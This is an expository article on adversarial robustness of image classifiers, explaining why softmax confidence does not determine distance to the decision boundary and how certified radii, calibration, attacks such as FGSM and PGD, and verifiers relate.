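# Certified Radius and Softmax Confidence as Measures of Adversarial Robustness

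## Classifiers, scores and adversarial examples

A classifier is a program that assigns every input to one class from a fixed list. For example, it might label a photograph "dog" or "truck", or a PDF file "legitimate" or "malicious". Most image classifiers today are neural networks, and they usually output a number between 0 and 1 along with the class. This number is commonly called confidence. *Do You See What I See?* (2022), an overview of automated image and video analysis, describes it as the degree of certainty behind the prediction, which is how most users interpret it.

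Suppose the camera system in a car outputs "stop sign, 99%". The 99% doesn't measure how much someone would have to alter the picture to change the answer, because the network computes it from that picture alone, without examining similar pictures. The certified radius is a proved lower bound on how far an input must move before the predicted class can change, but it usually takes much more work to obtain. The difference between the two measures is easiest to see from how a network computes its percentage.

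### From pixels to a percentage

A digital colour picture is a list of numbers, three per pixel (red, green and blue), each a whole number of grey levels from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide these by 255, so that they run from 0 to 1. The network then puts the list through a series of layers. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, write out the steps for the common ReLU type. Layer $k$ takes the output $g_{k-1}$ of the layer before it, multiplies it by a matrix of weights $W_k$, adds a vector $b_k$, and sets every negative entry to zero:

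$$g_k = \max(0,\; W_k\, g_{k-1} + b_k)$$

The last layer does not set negative values to zero. It outputs one number per class, called a score or logit, which can be negative and has no unit or fixed range. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score.

Softmax is the function that makes percentages out of scores. If $z_i$ is the score of class $i$, its softmax output is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

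Softmax takes the exponential of each score, which makes every term positive, and divides by the total, which makes the terms sum to 1. If the scores are 7 for "stop sign", 2 for "speed limit" and 1 for "yield", the exponentials are about 1096.6, 7.4 and 2.7. They add up to 1106.7, so the outputs are about 0.991, 0.007 and 0.002. The softmax confidence is the largest output, here about 99%.

Two things about this calculation matter later. Softmax keeps the order of the scores, so it never changes which class wins. And it depends only on the differences between scores: 107, 102 and 101 would give the same three outputs. What produces the 99% here is mostly the margin, the lead of the highest score over the second highest, and a margin of 5 is already enough. (With scores of 4, 2 and 1 the confidence would be 84%.)

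Hein and colleagues note that softmax is the correct way to turn scores into an estimate of each class's probability given the input when a network is trained to minimise cross-entropy, the standard loss. Calibration measures how well such estimates match the actual share of correct answers. It concerns averages over many inputs, so an attacker may still be able to fool a well-calibrated network with a single input.

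### The decision boundary and the size of a change

Every possible picture can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number in the list. The network assigns each point a class, which divides the space into regions, and the decision boundary is where these regions meet. On the boundary, the two highest scores are tied. As a picture moves across it, the scores change continuously but the predicted class changes abruptly. In a ReLU network, the boundary is made of flat pieces because the space divides into finitely many polytopes, and within each polytope the scores are linear functions of the input plus a constant.

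The question about the stop sign has now become geometric: how far is this picture from the nearest point of the boundary? That needs a ruler, and there are several. Write $\delta$ for the list of changes to a picture, one entry per colour value. The two most common measures of its size are

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

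The L2 norm is straight-line distance. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, however many values change. Some work uses the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes, or L0, which counts the values that differ.

How big is an L2 change of 1? It depends on how the attacker spends it, and on the size of the picture. Two collections of photographs supply most of the test images in this field. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 small colour pictures, 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as "airplane" and "frog", so each picture is a list of 3,072 numbers. The version of ImageNet that researchers normally use has over a million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and networks usually take them in at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. For a CIFAR-10 picture on the 0–1 scale the arithmetic looks like this:

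| Change to the picture | L2 size | L-infinity size |
|---|---|---|
| One colour channel of one pixel, by 36 grey levels | 0.14 (36/255) | 0.14 |
| One colour channel of one pixel, from black to full | 1 | 1 |
| Every value, by 1 grey level | 0.22 | 0.004 |
| Every value, by 8 grey levels | 1.74 | 0.03 |

Shifting the whole picture by one grey level is a larger change in the L2 norm than shifting one channel of one pixel by 36 levels, but it is 36 times smaller in the L-infinity norm. Neither norm measures what a person would notice. Any claim that a classifier is robust therefore has to come with a threat model, a statement of which changes the attacker can make, such as all changes with an L2 norm of up to 36/255.

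### The first adversarial examples

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces attacks of this kind back to a 1988 paper by Kearns and Li and to 2004 work on spam filters. The modern literature began in 2013 with two groups working independently.

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017) is a computer security paper from a 2013 conference, posted online four years later. It set a maximum distance from the original input and used gradient descent to search for the worst input within it. The gradient shows which small change lowers the "malicious" score fastest. The attacker makes that change, recomputes the gradient, and repeats. The realistic test used a detector of malicious PDF files that counted keywords. Removing keywords tends to break a file, so the attacker could only add them. Against a linear classifier, 5 to 10 additions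 were almost always enough to evade detection.

They also explained why an attacker should aim for a high-confidence error rather than stop at the decision boundary. An input that only just crosses the boundary is classified as malicious again as soon as the defender shifts the threshold slightly. This strategy makes it difficult to detect attacks by looking for low confidence, since the attack optimises for high confidence.

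The other group, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, worked on image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), they looked for the smallest L2 change to an image that would make a network output a class of their choosing, while keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. They called the altered images adversarial examples, and found one that was hard to tell from the original for every network and picture they tried. In one set of ImageNet pictures, the network AlexNet labelled all the altered versions "ostrich". The average distortion was 0.0065, which is less than 2 grey levels on a scale of 0 to 255.

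Szegedy and colleagues compared adversarial changes with random noise on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For one small network, adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel were enough to make it misclassify every training image. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused a 5% error rate. The harmful directions are therefore rare and an attacker has to search for them, so testing with random noise tells a designer little about how a network will perform under attack. The altered digits often caused errors in other networks too, at rates from 2% to 87% depending on the pair, so an attacker can sometimes prepare an attack on a substitute network without seeing the target.

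The best-known picture in the field comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. A network called GoogLeNet classified a photograph as "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a change too faint to see, it classified the photograph as "gibbon" with 99.3%. Their recipe, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

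Here $J$ is the training loss for the picture $x$ with its true class $y$, and $\nabla_x J$ is its gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each colour value increases the loss. The attack changes every value by the same small amount $\varepsilon$, in the direction that increases the loss. For the panda, $\varepsilon$ corresponded to one grey level, the smallest step in an 8-bit image. Changing all 150,528 values by that amount gives a perturbation with an L2 size of about 1.5.

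Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such small changes can be enough because their effects add up across many inputs. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of $n$ values, with weights of average magnitude $m$. Moving each value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of values even though each value changes by only $\varepsilon$. With 150,528 values, an average weight magnitude of 0.01 and a step of 1/255, the score rises by 5.9, more than the margin in the stop sign example. Deep networks are not linear, but they argue that designers build them to be close to linear because that makes them easier to train.

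Other altered images also produced confident errors like the 99.3% for the gibbon. On MNIST, a stronger type of network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The $\varepsilon$ was much larger, at 0.25, but the digits were still readable.

In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) plotted the margin of an ordinary network, a ResNet-56, around one CIFAR-10 picture. The margin at the picture itself was 10.2, which with ten classes means a softmax confidence of at least 99.96%. It fell to zero within an L2 distance of about 0.07, equivalent to changing one channel of one pixel by 18 grey levels.

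All of these attacks edit files, but an attacker can also alter physical objects. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The classifier they attacked gave their chosen class in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) found commercial cars harder to fool. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, they tried published methods for hiding signs on four commercial car models, and 28 of 30 combinations had no effect, while the other two worked every time. They attribute many of the failures to the cars storing a detected sign until they have driven past it, which means a hiding attack has to succeed at every moment, while a fake sign has to succeed only once. In *T2I-Based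 Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) made fake signs from printed images that pass for logos or graffiti, and had a 97% success rate on two commercial systems.

### Defences that pass tests and defences with a proof

The most successful practical defence is adversarial training: generate adversarial examples against the current network, attach the correct labels, train on them, and repeat. In the MNIST experiment of Goodfellow and colleagues this cut the error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. (On the remaining errors the average confidence was still 81.4%.) Aleksander Madry and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), trained against a stronger attack, projected gradient descent, which takes many small gradient steps and pulls the picture back inside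 the permitted distance after each one. The training problem is then a contest between two optimisations:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} J(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

The inner part picks the worst change $\delta$ for each training picture, and the outer part adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to do well on the changed pictures. Madry's group expected a network that withstands this attack to withstand any other attack that uses gradients. According to Brau and colleagues, the best network of this kind on CIFAR-10 reaches about 74% accuracy under attack after training on 300 million generated images.

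That 74% is the share of pictures on which the attacks people tried did not work. Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a large network, so both the training and the test rely on the worst change that a search happened to find, and a better search may find a worse one. This has happened repeatedly. A defence called defensive distillation cut the success rate of the attacks of its day from 95% to 0.5%, but *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced new attacks that succeeded every time. An earlier hint of the problem came in 2013, in the PDF experiment of Biggio and colleagues, where the neural networks looked much more robust than the other classifiers only because their gradients were nearly flat and the search stalled. Once the attack also steered towards typical harmless files, it got through far more often. A certified defence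 replaces the search with a proof that no change below a stated size alters the predicted class, which covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. However, a network may withstand every such change without anyone being able to prove it.

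## What a softmax score says, and why it does not fix a distance

Softmax confidence requires no computation beyond the prediction itself, but even a very high value does not prove robustness. It can be used to estimate the probability that the predicted class is correct, and there is a standard way to check how good that estimate is.

### What calibration promises

A classifier is calibrated if 80% of its predictions are correct among the inputs where it reports 80% confidence, and likewise at every other level. The usual measure of the shortfall is the expected calibration error, which Guo and colleagues used in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, compute it by sorting $N$ test inputs into $K$ buckets by confidence. For each bucket $B_k$ they take the share of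 correct predictions, $\text{acc}(B_k)$, and the average confidence, $\text{conf}(B_k)$, and then average the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{|B_k|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_k) - \text{conf}(B_k)\big|$$

Suppose a network classifies 1,000 pictures. On 600 of them, its average confidence is 99% and its accuracy is 95%. On another 300, its average confidence is 80% and its accuracy is 70%, and on the last 100, both are 50%. The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0, or 5.4 percentage points.

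When a classifier is calibrated, 99% of the photographs it labels with 99% confidence are labeled correctly. Calibration doesn't measure how the classifier would respond if someone altered one of those photographs. A classifier can also be calibrated without being useful. With ten equally common classes, a network that always answers "frog" with 10% confidence has a calibration error of zero.

Guo and colleagues found that modern networks tend to be over-confident, and Qin and colleagues saw the same in three image classifiers with accuracies of 91.4% (CIFAR-10), 79.2% (CIFAR-100) and 77.7% (ImageNet). In *Softmax is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026) show the same problem in a ResNet-56, which gave confidences of 1.0 and 0.998 to two CIFAR-100 pictures. It classified the first correctly but got the second wrong, ranking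 the true class 27th out of 100.

### Temperature changes the confidence and leaves the boundary alone

The simplest repair is temperature scaling, which also goes back to the 2017 paper by Guo and colleagues. It divides every score by the same positive number $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The designer picks $T$ using pictures held back from training, so that confidence matches accuracy as closely as possible. An over-confident network needs a $T$ above 1. For the stop sign with scores of 7, 2 and 1, the effect looks like this:

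| Temperature | Softmax confidence in "stop sign" |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.995% |
| 1 | 99.1% |
| 2 | 88.3% |
| 5 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 46.4% |

The predicted class is the same in every row. The distance to the decision boundary is also the same, because scores that tie on the boundary before the division still tie after it. For any picture that isn't on the boundary, you can get any confidence between $1/n$ (with $n$ classes) and 1 by choosing the temperature.

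With three or more classes, temperature can even change which of two pictures gets the higher confidence. For example, in a ten-class problem, one picture's top score might be 2 above the second-highest score and far above the other eight, while another picture's top score is 3 above each of the other nine. At $T = 1$ the confidences are 88% and 69%. At $T = 0.25$ they are 99.97% and 99.99%, so the second picture now has the higher confidence.

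### The missing premise

The general argument against reading a distance off a confidence has three steps:

1. A certified radius of $r$ is a claim about every input within distance $r$ of the given one: they all get the same class.
2. Softmax confidence depends only on the scores at the given input.
3. For any scores at that input, and any distance above zero, there is a classifier with exactly those scores there and a different class just beyond that distance.

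No softmax confidence below 100%, however high, implies a radius of any particular size. Deriving a radius also requires a limit on how fast the scores can change. If the margin can fall by at most $L$ per unit of distance, a margin of $m$ cannot reach zero within a distance of $m/L$. The section on Lipschitz bounds uses this to convert softmax odds into a radius.

Linear classifiers are enough to show that the third step holds for two classes. Take inputs $x$ made of two numbers, and let $g(x) = w \cdot x + b$ be the score of one class minus the score of the other. The softmax confidence is $1/(1+e^{-|g|})$, and the L2 distance to the boundary is $|g|/\|w\|_2$. With $b = 0$, three choices of weights and inputs give:

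| Classifier | Weights $w$ | Input $x$ | Score difference | Confidence | Boundary distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 62% | 0.5 |
| B | (10, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 5 | 99.3% | 0.5 |
| C | (100, 0) | (0.05, 0) | 5 | 99.3% | 0.05 |

A and B have very different confidences at the same distance from the boundary. B and C have the same confidence, even though the input to C is ten times closer to the boundary. All three classifiers assign the same label to every input, because each has its boundary where the first number is zero. B is A at a temperature of 0.1, and C is A at 0.01.

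The same recipe works for any pair of values. To get a confidence $c$ between 50% and 100% at a distance $d$, choose weights with

$$\|w\|_2 = \frac{1}{d}\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

and place the input accordingly. A confidence of 99.9% at a distance of 0.001 needs weights of length 6,907, which is large but breaks no rule.

One might reply that these examples cheat, since calibration would rule out most of these temperatures. It would, but the distance would still be free. Suppose all the data sit at two points, $(d, 0)$ and $(-d, 0)$, and the true class matches the side in 99.3% of cases. A classifier with weights $(5/d, 0)$ reports 99.3% at both points and is perfectly calibrated. This works for any $d$, so even a perfectly calibrated 99.3% is compatible with any distance. (Calibration can also break down under attack. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*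 (2024) proposes a guaranteed upper limit on the calibration error in that case, which belongs with the later discussion of attacks on confidence.)

### Two networks and one picture

Real networks behave like the linear examples. The ResNet-56 lost its margin of 10.2 within a distance of about 0.07 from a CIFAR-10 picture. Brau and colleagues also plotted, around the same picture, a network whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1 by design, so its margin can fall by at most $\sqrt{2}$ per unit of L2 distance. This network had a certified radius of about 0.24.

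By the formula, that radius corresponds to a margin of 0.24 × $\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.34. With ten classes, applying softmax directly to such scores gives a confidence between 13% and 59%, depending on how far behind the other classes are. The ResNet-56's confidence was at least 99.96%. So the network with much lower confidence was more than three times as robust on this picture. This comparison holds because the ResNet's prediction had already changed at a distance of 0.07, while the other network's prediction provably cannot change within 0.24.

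The ResNet's margin fell at an average rate of about 146 per unit of distance on the way to the boundary, roughly a hundred times the maximum rate for the other network. One picture can't establish how large the difference usually is, but it does show that a larger margin or higher confidence doesn't always mean a larger distance.

### Confidence stops moving near 100%

Softmax also loses information near the top of its range. Akhavan Attar and colleagues point out that confidence $p$ increases at the rate $p(1-p)$ as the highest score rises. This rate is 0.24 at a confidence of 60%, 0.0099 at 99% and 0.0004 at 99.96%. Eventually the computer rounds the confidence to exactly 1, which happens at a margin of about 17 with two classes and 32-bit floating point.

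An attack can keep raising a class's logit, its score before softmax, long after the confidence reaches 1. In *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018) repeatedly altered a photograph of an arctic fox to raise a ResNet-50's logit for "radio". The three altered images they kept all had a confidence of 1, but their top logits were around 100, 500 and 4,000. The highest logit for any genuine picture in the ImageNet validation set was about 52, and the highest for "radio" was about 23. Confidence alone doesn't distinguish the three images from one another or from an easily classified photograph.

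They also produced the opposite effect by raising the scores of two classes together. Confidence depends on differences between scores, so it can stay just above 50% while both scores rise higher than they do for any natural image. They made 2,000 attack images using one network, VGG-16, and tested them on another, ResNet-50. In the two-class version of the attack, VGG-16's confidence stayed near 60% even as more and more of the images fooled ResNet-50, so low confidence did not indicate a weak attack.

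In a follow-up paper, *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019) trained a small network on two classes that a straight line can separate. As they moved a point away from the boundary, the top raw score kept rising while softmax levelled off. To catch images that an attack has pushed too far, they proposed flagging any image whose top raw score is well above the normal range for its class, measured in multiples of the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the scores). With the threshold set at three times that range above the upper quartile, the rule flagged only 0.009% of genuine ImageNet images for a ResNet-50. The rule misses attacks that stop while the score is still in the normal range.

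### Is the raw score a distance?

If scores keep growing where softmax levels off, perhaps the score itself can serve as the measure of distance. Akhavan Attar and colleagues make this assumption. Writing $\delta(x)$ for the boundary distance and $f_k(x)$ for the score of class $k$, they state that

$$\delta(x) \propto \max_k f_k(x)$$

They don't prove it, but cite Hein and colleagues, whose analysis concerns inputs so far out that a ReLU network has settled into a single linear piece. (The high confidence that results there is a problem of its own, which a later section covers.)

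For a linear classifier with two classes, scores $g/2$ and $-g/2$, and $b = 0$, the top score is exactly the boundary distance times $\|w\|_2/2$. This factor still depends on the classifier and is 0.5 for A, 5 for B and 50 for C.

Outside that case the relation can fail. Adding 100 to every score changes the top score but doesn't move the boundary, so the margin would be a better measure of distance than the top score. But the margin only tracks distance if it falls at the same rate around every input, and ordinary training doesn't enforce that. The class with the second highest score also needn't be the one with the nearest boundary. Suppose the top class leads the runner-up by 2 and the third class by 3, and these leads shrink by 1 and 3 per unit of distance, respectively. Then the boundary with the runner-up is at distance 2, and the boundary with the third class is at distance 1. The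 relation between top score and distance also seems to fail in practice for the two-class attack images of Ozbulak and colleagues. Their top scores are enormous, but the two highest scores are nearly tied, so the images are probably very close to the boundary.

The practical method of Akhavan Attar and colleagues doesn't depend on the relation being exact. It is a form of conformal prediction, in which the classifier outputs a set of classes that contains the true one with a chosen probability. They use the raw scores to make the sets smaller for easy pictures and larger for hard ones. On CIFAR-100, with a 99% chance of including the true class, the average set shrank from 25.8 classes to 22.9 with one standard scoring rule. The 99% guarantee depends on new pictures coming from the same source as those used for tuning. The geometry only gives a reason to expect smaller sets, and the experiments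 can support that expectation without showing that scores are distances.

### Confidence and distance are correlated

A better objection is that examples like A, B and C show only what could happen, and that confidence might still follow distance closely enough to be useful in the networks people actually train.

Qin and colleagues compared softmax confidence with distance to the decision boundary. They estimated the distance for each test picture using the L2 attack of Carlini and Wagner, which searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction. They then sorted the pictures by distance into ten equal groups. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, average confidence and accuracy both rose with distance. Confidence and distance are therefore correlated, at least between group averages within one network.

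However, confidence exceeded accuracy in every group, and the gap was generally widest for the pictures that were easiest to attack. For the most robust pictures, the calibration error was close to zero. ImageNet was a partial exception because its least robust group was fairly well calibrated, which Qin and colleagues suggest may be due to the larger training set and less overfitting. Confidence thus tends to be most inflated near the decision boundary, which makes it less useful as a warning. The pictures that were easiest to attack also had the most variable outputs when Qin and colleagues trained the same network five times.

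Confidence was useless for sorting the training pictures because nearly all the values were close to 100%. Qin and colleagues instead used estimated distances to decide how much to soften each picture's training label, which improved calibration.

The correlation between confidence and robustness can reverse across different networks. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022) compares more than 70 adversarially robust networks with conventionally trained counterparts and finds that the robust ones are generally less confident. Someone who chose the network with the higher average confidence could easily pick the less robust one.

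If distance contains information that confidence lacks, it might also be better for detecting mistakes. Yan and Weng (2025) tested this in *RAT* using L-infinity distances. They estimated each distance with an attack that computes one gradient to choose a direction, then searches along it for the point where the prediction changes. This search can miss a closer boundary, so the estimates are not certificates. In a standard ResNet-18, the median estimated distance was 0.00089 for correct predictions and 0.00017 for wrong ones.

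They then compared estimated distance with softmax confidence as a way of detecting errors. One of their measures, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction gets a higher value than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They also report how many correct predictions a user would have to flag in order to catch 95% of the errors. These are the results for networks trained with their method, which pushes the boundary away from pictures the network gets right and towards those it gets wrong:

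| Data and network | Measure | AUROC | Correct predictions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28 | Softmax confidence | 0.937 | 33.8% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28 | Estimated distance | 0.959 | 13.7% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Softmax confidence | 0.868 | 47.4% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Estimated distance | 0.847 | 53.1% |

Neither measure is the obvious choice for catching ordinary mistakes. Distance did better on CIFAR-10, although the 33.8% varied widely between runs, and softmax did better on ImageNet. Estimating the distance was much slower in the CIFAR-10 test, at about 60 pictures per second compared with 952 for softmax. A cruder estimate, based on a linear approximation, ran at 825 pictures per second with almost the same AUROC.

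Catching mistakes and resisting attacks are different goals. When Yan and Weng applied plain adversarial training to the ResNet-18, the median estimated distance to the decision boundary nearly quadrupled for correct predictions, to 0.0033, and nearly tripled for wrong ones, to 0.0005. The AUROC for detecting mistakes barely changed, going from 0.829 to 0.825, because the boundary had moved away from both.

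For ordinary inputs, softmax confidence is a sensible way to choose which predictions a person should check. A hospital could have a doctor review every scan with a confidence below 95%, and measure on past scans how many errors that would catch. The measured rate applies to new scans that arise in the same way as the old ones. It doesn't apply to inputs that an attacker has picked because the correlation between confidence and correctness fails on them. The panda that GoogLeNet classified as a gibbon had a confidence of 99.3%, so it would have passed without review. An attacker can also change the confidence without changing the predicted class, as a later section describes.

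### Where softmax does fix a distance

Confidence and boundary distance do constrain each other in one space, the space of features. The earlier layers of a typical network compute a list of numbers, called features, from the picture's pixels, and the last layer turns this list into scores by a linear step. The whole classifier is therefore linear in feature space, and its weights are known.

Yousefzadeh (2023), in *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning*, uses this to derive limits in both directions. Let $W_i$ be the weights for class $i$ in the last layer. Let $\rho$ be the smallest value of $\|W_i - W_j\|_2$ over all pairs of classes, and $\rho'$ the largest. If a feature list lies at distance $d$ from the nearest boundary in feature space, and there are $n$ classes, then the confidence $p$ satisfies

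$$\frac{e^{\rho d}}{e^{\rho d} + n - 1} \;\le\; p \;\le\; \frac{e^{\rho' d}}{e^{\rho' d} + 1}$$

The winning class $i$ leads class $j$ by the distance to their shared boundary times $\|W_i - W_j\|_2$. If every boundary is at least $d$ away, every lead is at least $\rho d$, and confidence is lowest when all $n - 1$ other classes trail by exactly $\rho d$. For the upper limit, the class across the nearest boundary trails by at most $\rho' d$, and confidence is highest when the remaining classes contribute nothing to the softmax denominator.

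Yousefzadeh computed both constants for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10. The network, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches, had 768 features, and the constants were $\rho$ = 0.876 and $\rho'$ = 0.969. A feature distance of 3 guarantees a confidence of at least 60%, and a distance of about 5 guarantees 90%. At a distance of 0.42 or less, the confidence cannot exceed 60%.

Solving the two inequalities for $d$ gives a range of distances for each confidence. For this network, features classified with 99% confidence lie between 4.7 and 7.8 from the nearest boundary. This narrow range follows from the softmax output and the last layer's weights alone. The weights of a linear layer limit how fast its scores can change, which is the premise that was missing earlier.

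But an attacker changes pixels, and can move the features only through the earlier layers. If those layers move the features by at most $K$ for each unit of change in the picture, a feature distance of 4.7 guarantees an input distance of at least $4.7/K$. With $K = 1$, that is enormous for a CIFAR-10 picture. With $K = 1{,}000$, it is 0.0047, about one grey level in one colour channel of one pixel. The last layer's weights give no information about $K$, which is especially hard to bound for a vision transformer because, as Brau and colleagues explain, standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant over unrestricted inputs.

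A short distance in feature space doesn't imply a short distance in input space. The nearest boundary point in feature space may be a combination of features that no picture produces, in which case the attacker has to reach a more distant boundary point that some picture does produce. The distance that matters for an attack depends on the whole network, from pixels to scores.

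## Distance to the decision boundary and how a radius is proved

The boundary distance of an input is the size of the smallest change that alters its predicted class. If $C(x)$ is the class that a classifier predicts for $x$, the distance is the solution of a minimization problem:

$$d(x) = \min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x+\delta) \neq C(x)$$

(Strictly, the distance is a limit, because the scores tie on the boundary itself and the class changes just beyond it.)

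For a linear classifier with two classes and a score difference of $g(x) = w \cdot x + b$, the L2 distance is $|g(x)|/\|w\|_2$, as in the earlier examples. In the L-infinity norm, an attacker can move every coordinate by the full $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its weight, which lowers $g$ by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. This is the fast gradient sign method, and on a linear classifier no attack of the same size does better. The L-infinity distance is therefore

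$$d_\infty(x) = \frac{|g(x)|}{\|w\|_1}$$

With $w = (3, 4)$ and $g(x) = 20$, the L2 distance is 20/5 = 4 and the L-infinity distance is 20/7, or about 2.9. With more than two classes, the same formula gives the distance to each rival class, using the difference between the predicted class's weights and the rival's. The smallest of these distances is the distance to the decision boundary.

### When the output is not the distance

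A classifier on the plane assigns one class where $f(x) = \|x\|_2^2 - 1$ is positive and another where it is negative. Its decision boundary is the circle of radius 1 centered at the origin. At a point with $\|x\|_2 = 2$, the output $f(x)$ is 3 and the distance to the boundary is 1. At a point with $\|x\|_2 = 3$, the output is 8 and the distance is 2, so the distance is not a fixed multiple of the output.

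A common way to estimate the distance is to treat the function as linear near the input and divide the output by the length of the gradient. DeepFool, an attack from 2016, does this repeatedly. At $\|x\|_2 = 2$ the output is 3 and the gradient has length 4, so the first estimate is 3/4 = 0.75. The attack moves the input that far, to $\|x\|_2 = 1.25$, and recalculates. The next two steps, 0.225 and 0.025, bring it almost exactly to the circle, after a total distance of about 1.

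The first estimate was too low, but a one-step estimate can also be much too high. At $\|x\|_2 = 0.1$, inside the circle, the output is −0.99 and the gradient has length 0.2, so the estimate is 4.95, while the true distance is 0.9. The one-step estimate is therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound on the distance.

Fabio Brau and three colleagues studied the size of such errors in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks with Provable Estimation Error* (2022). They proposed two fast ways to search for the nearest boundary point and proved a limit on the error for inputs close enough to the boundary. Closeness helps because a smooth function can bend less over a short distance.

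Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, turn a limit on bending into bounds on both sides. Suppose the lead over a rival class is $m$, the gradient of that lead has length $s$, and the gradient changes by at most $K$ per unit of L2 distance. Then the distance to that class's boundary lies between

$$\frac{-s + \sqrt{s^2 + 2Km}}{K} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{s - \sqrt{s^2 - 2Km}}{K}$$

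For the circle, $K = 2$. At $\|x\|_2 = 2$ the formulas give a lower bound of 0.65 and an upper bound of 1, and the true distance is 1. At $\|x\|_2 = 1.25$ the bounds are 0.21 and 0.25, and the true distance is 0.25, so the range is narrower both in absolute terms and relative to the distance. The upper formula needs $s^2 \ge 2Km$, which fails near the centre of the circle, where the gradient is almost zero. Neither formula applies to ReLU networks, because their gradient jumps wherever a unit switches on or off.

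### Attacks bound the distance from above and certificates from below

Any successful attack gives an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary, however crude the search was. If a change of size 0.07 alters the class, the distance is at most 0.07. A failed attack gives no bound. A certificate gives a lower bound, and the true distance lies between the two bounds. Better attacks and better proofs can narrow that range.

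For some inputs, the available methods neither prove robustness at a given perturbation size nor find an adversarial example within it. Entesari and colleagues call the share of such inputs, among those classified correctly, the certification gap.

Terminology varies between research communities. Brau and colleagues distinguish robustness from certifiability. A classifier is robust at an input to changes of a given size if no change up to that size alters the class. It is certifiable if a program can compute a radius above zero within which no change alters the class. A classifier can have either property without the other.

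In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) adversarially trained a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 that seems robust but could not be certified. It classified 41.99% of the test pictures correctly under AutoAttack, the standard suite of attacks, with L-infinity changes of up to 8/255. A leading verifier, given 1,000 seconds for each of the first ten pictures, proved robustness for none of them. Ten is a small sample, and at a rate of 41.99% only about four of them would have survived the attacks.

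The opposite case is a linear classifier with small margins. Classifier C in the previous section has an exact certified radius that takes one division to compute, but it is only 0.05, at a confidence of 99.3%.

A verification program answers a yes-or-no question about a fixed perturbation size, such as whether every picture within 8/255 of a given picture gets the label "frog". A sound verifier never returns "yes" when the true answer is no. A complete verifier always returns "yes" or "no", with a counterexample if the answer is no, while an incomplete one may return "unknown". A certification program returns a size, such as the radius of 0.24 for the Lipschitz network described earlier.

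A complete verifier can also certify a radius by bisection. If the distance is known to lie between 0 and 1, the program tests a radius of 0.5, then 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the result, and so on. Ten tests narrow the range to about 0.001, but each may take minutes or hours.

A certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, which doesn't make it correct. If a network labels a truck "frog" with a certified radius of 0.24, every picture within 0.24 of it is also labelled "frog". Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, which counts only correct predictions:

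$$\text{certified accuracy at } \varepsilon = \frac{\text{test inputs classified correctly with a certified radius} \ge \varepsilon}{\text{all test inputs}}$$

The share of test inputs on which the network is correct and robust to perturbations of a given size lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack at that size.

### Why exact answers are expensive

A ReLU unit is either on, passing its input through unchanged, or off, outputting zero. Once you fix which units are on, the network is linear, and finding the worst change in a box of inputs is a linear program, which is routine to solve. But there are too many on-off patterns to check one by one. Even 300 units, a tiny network by today's standards, have $2^{300}$ patterns, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$.

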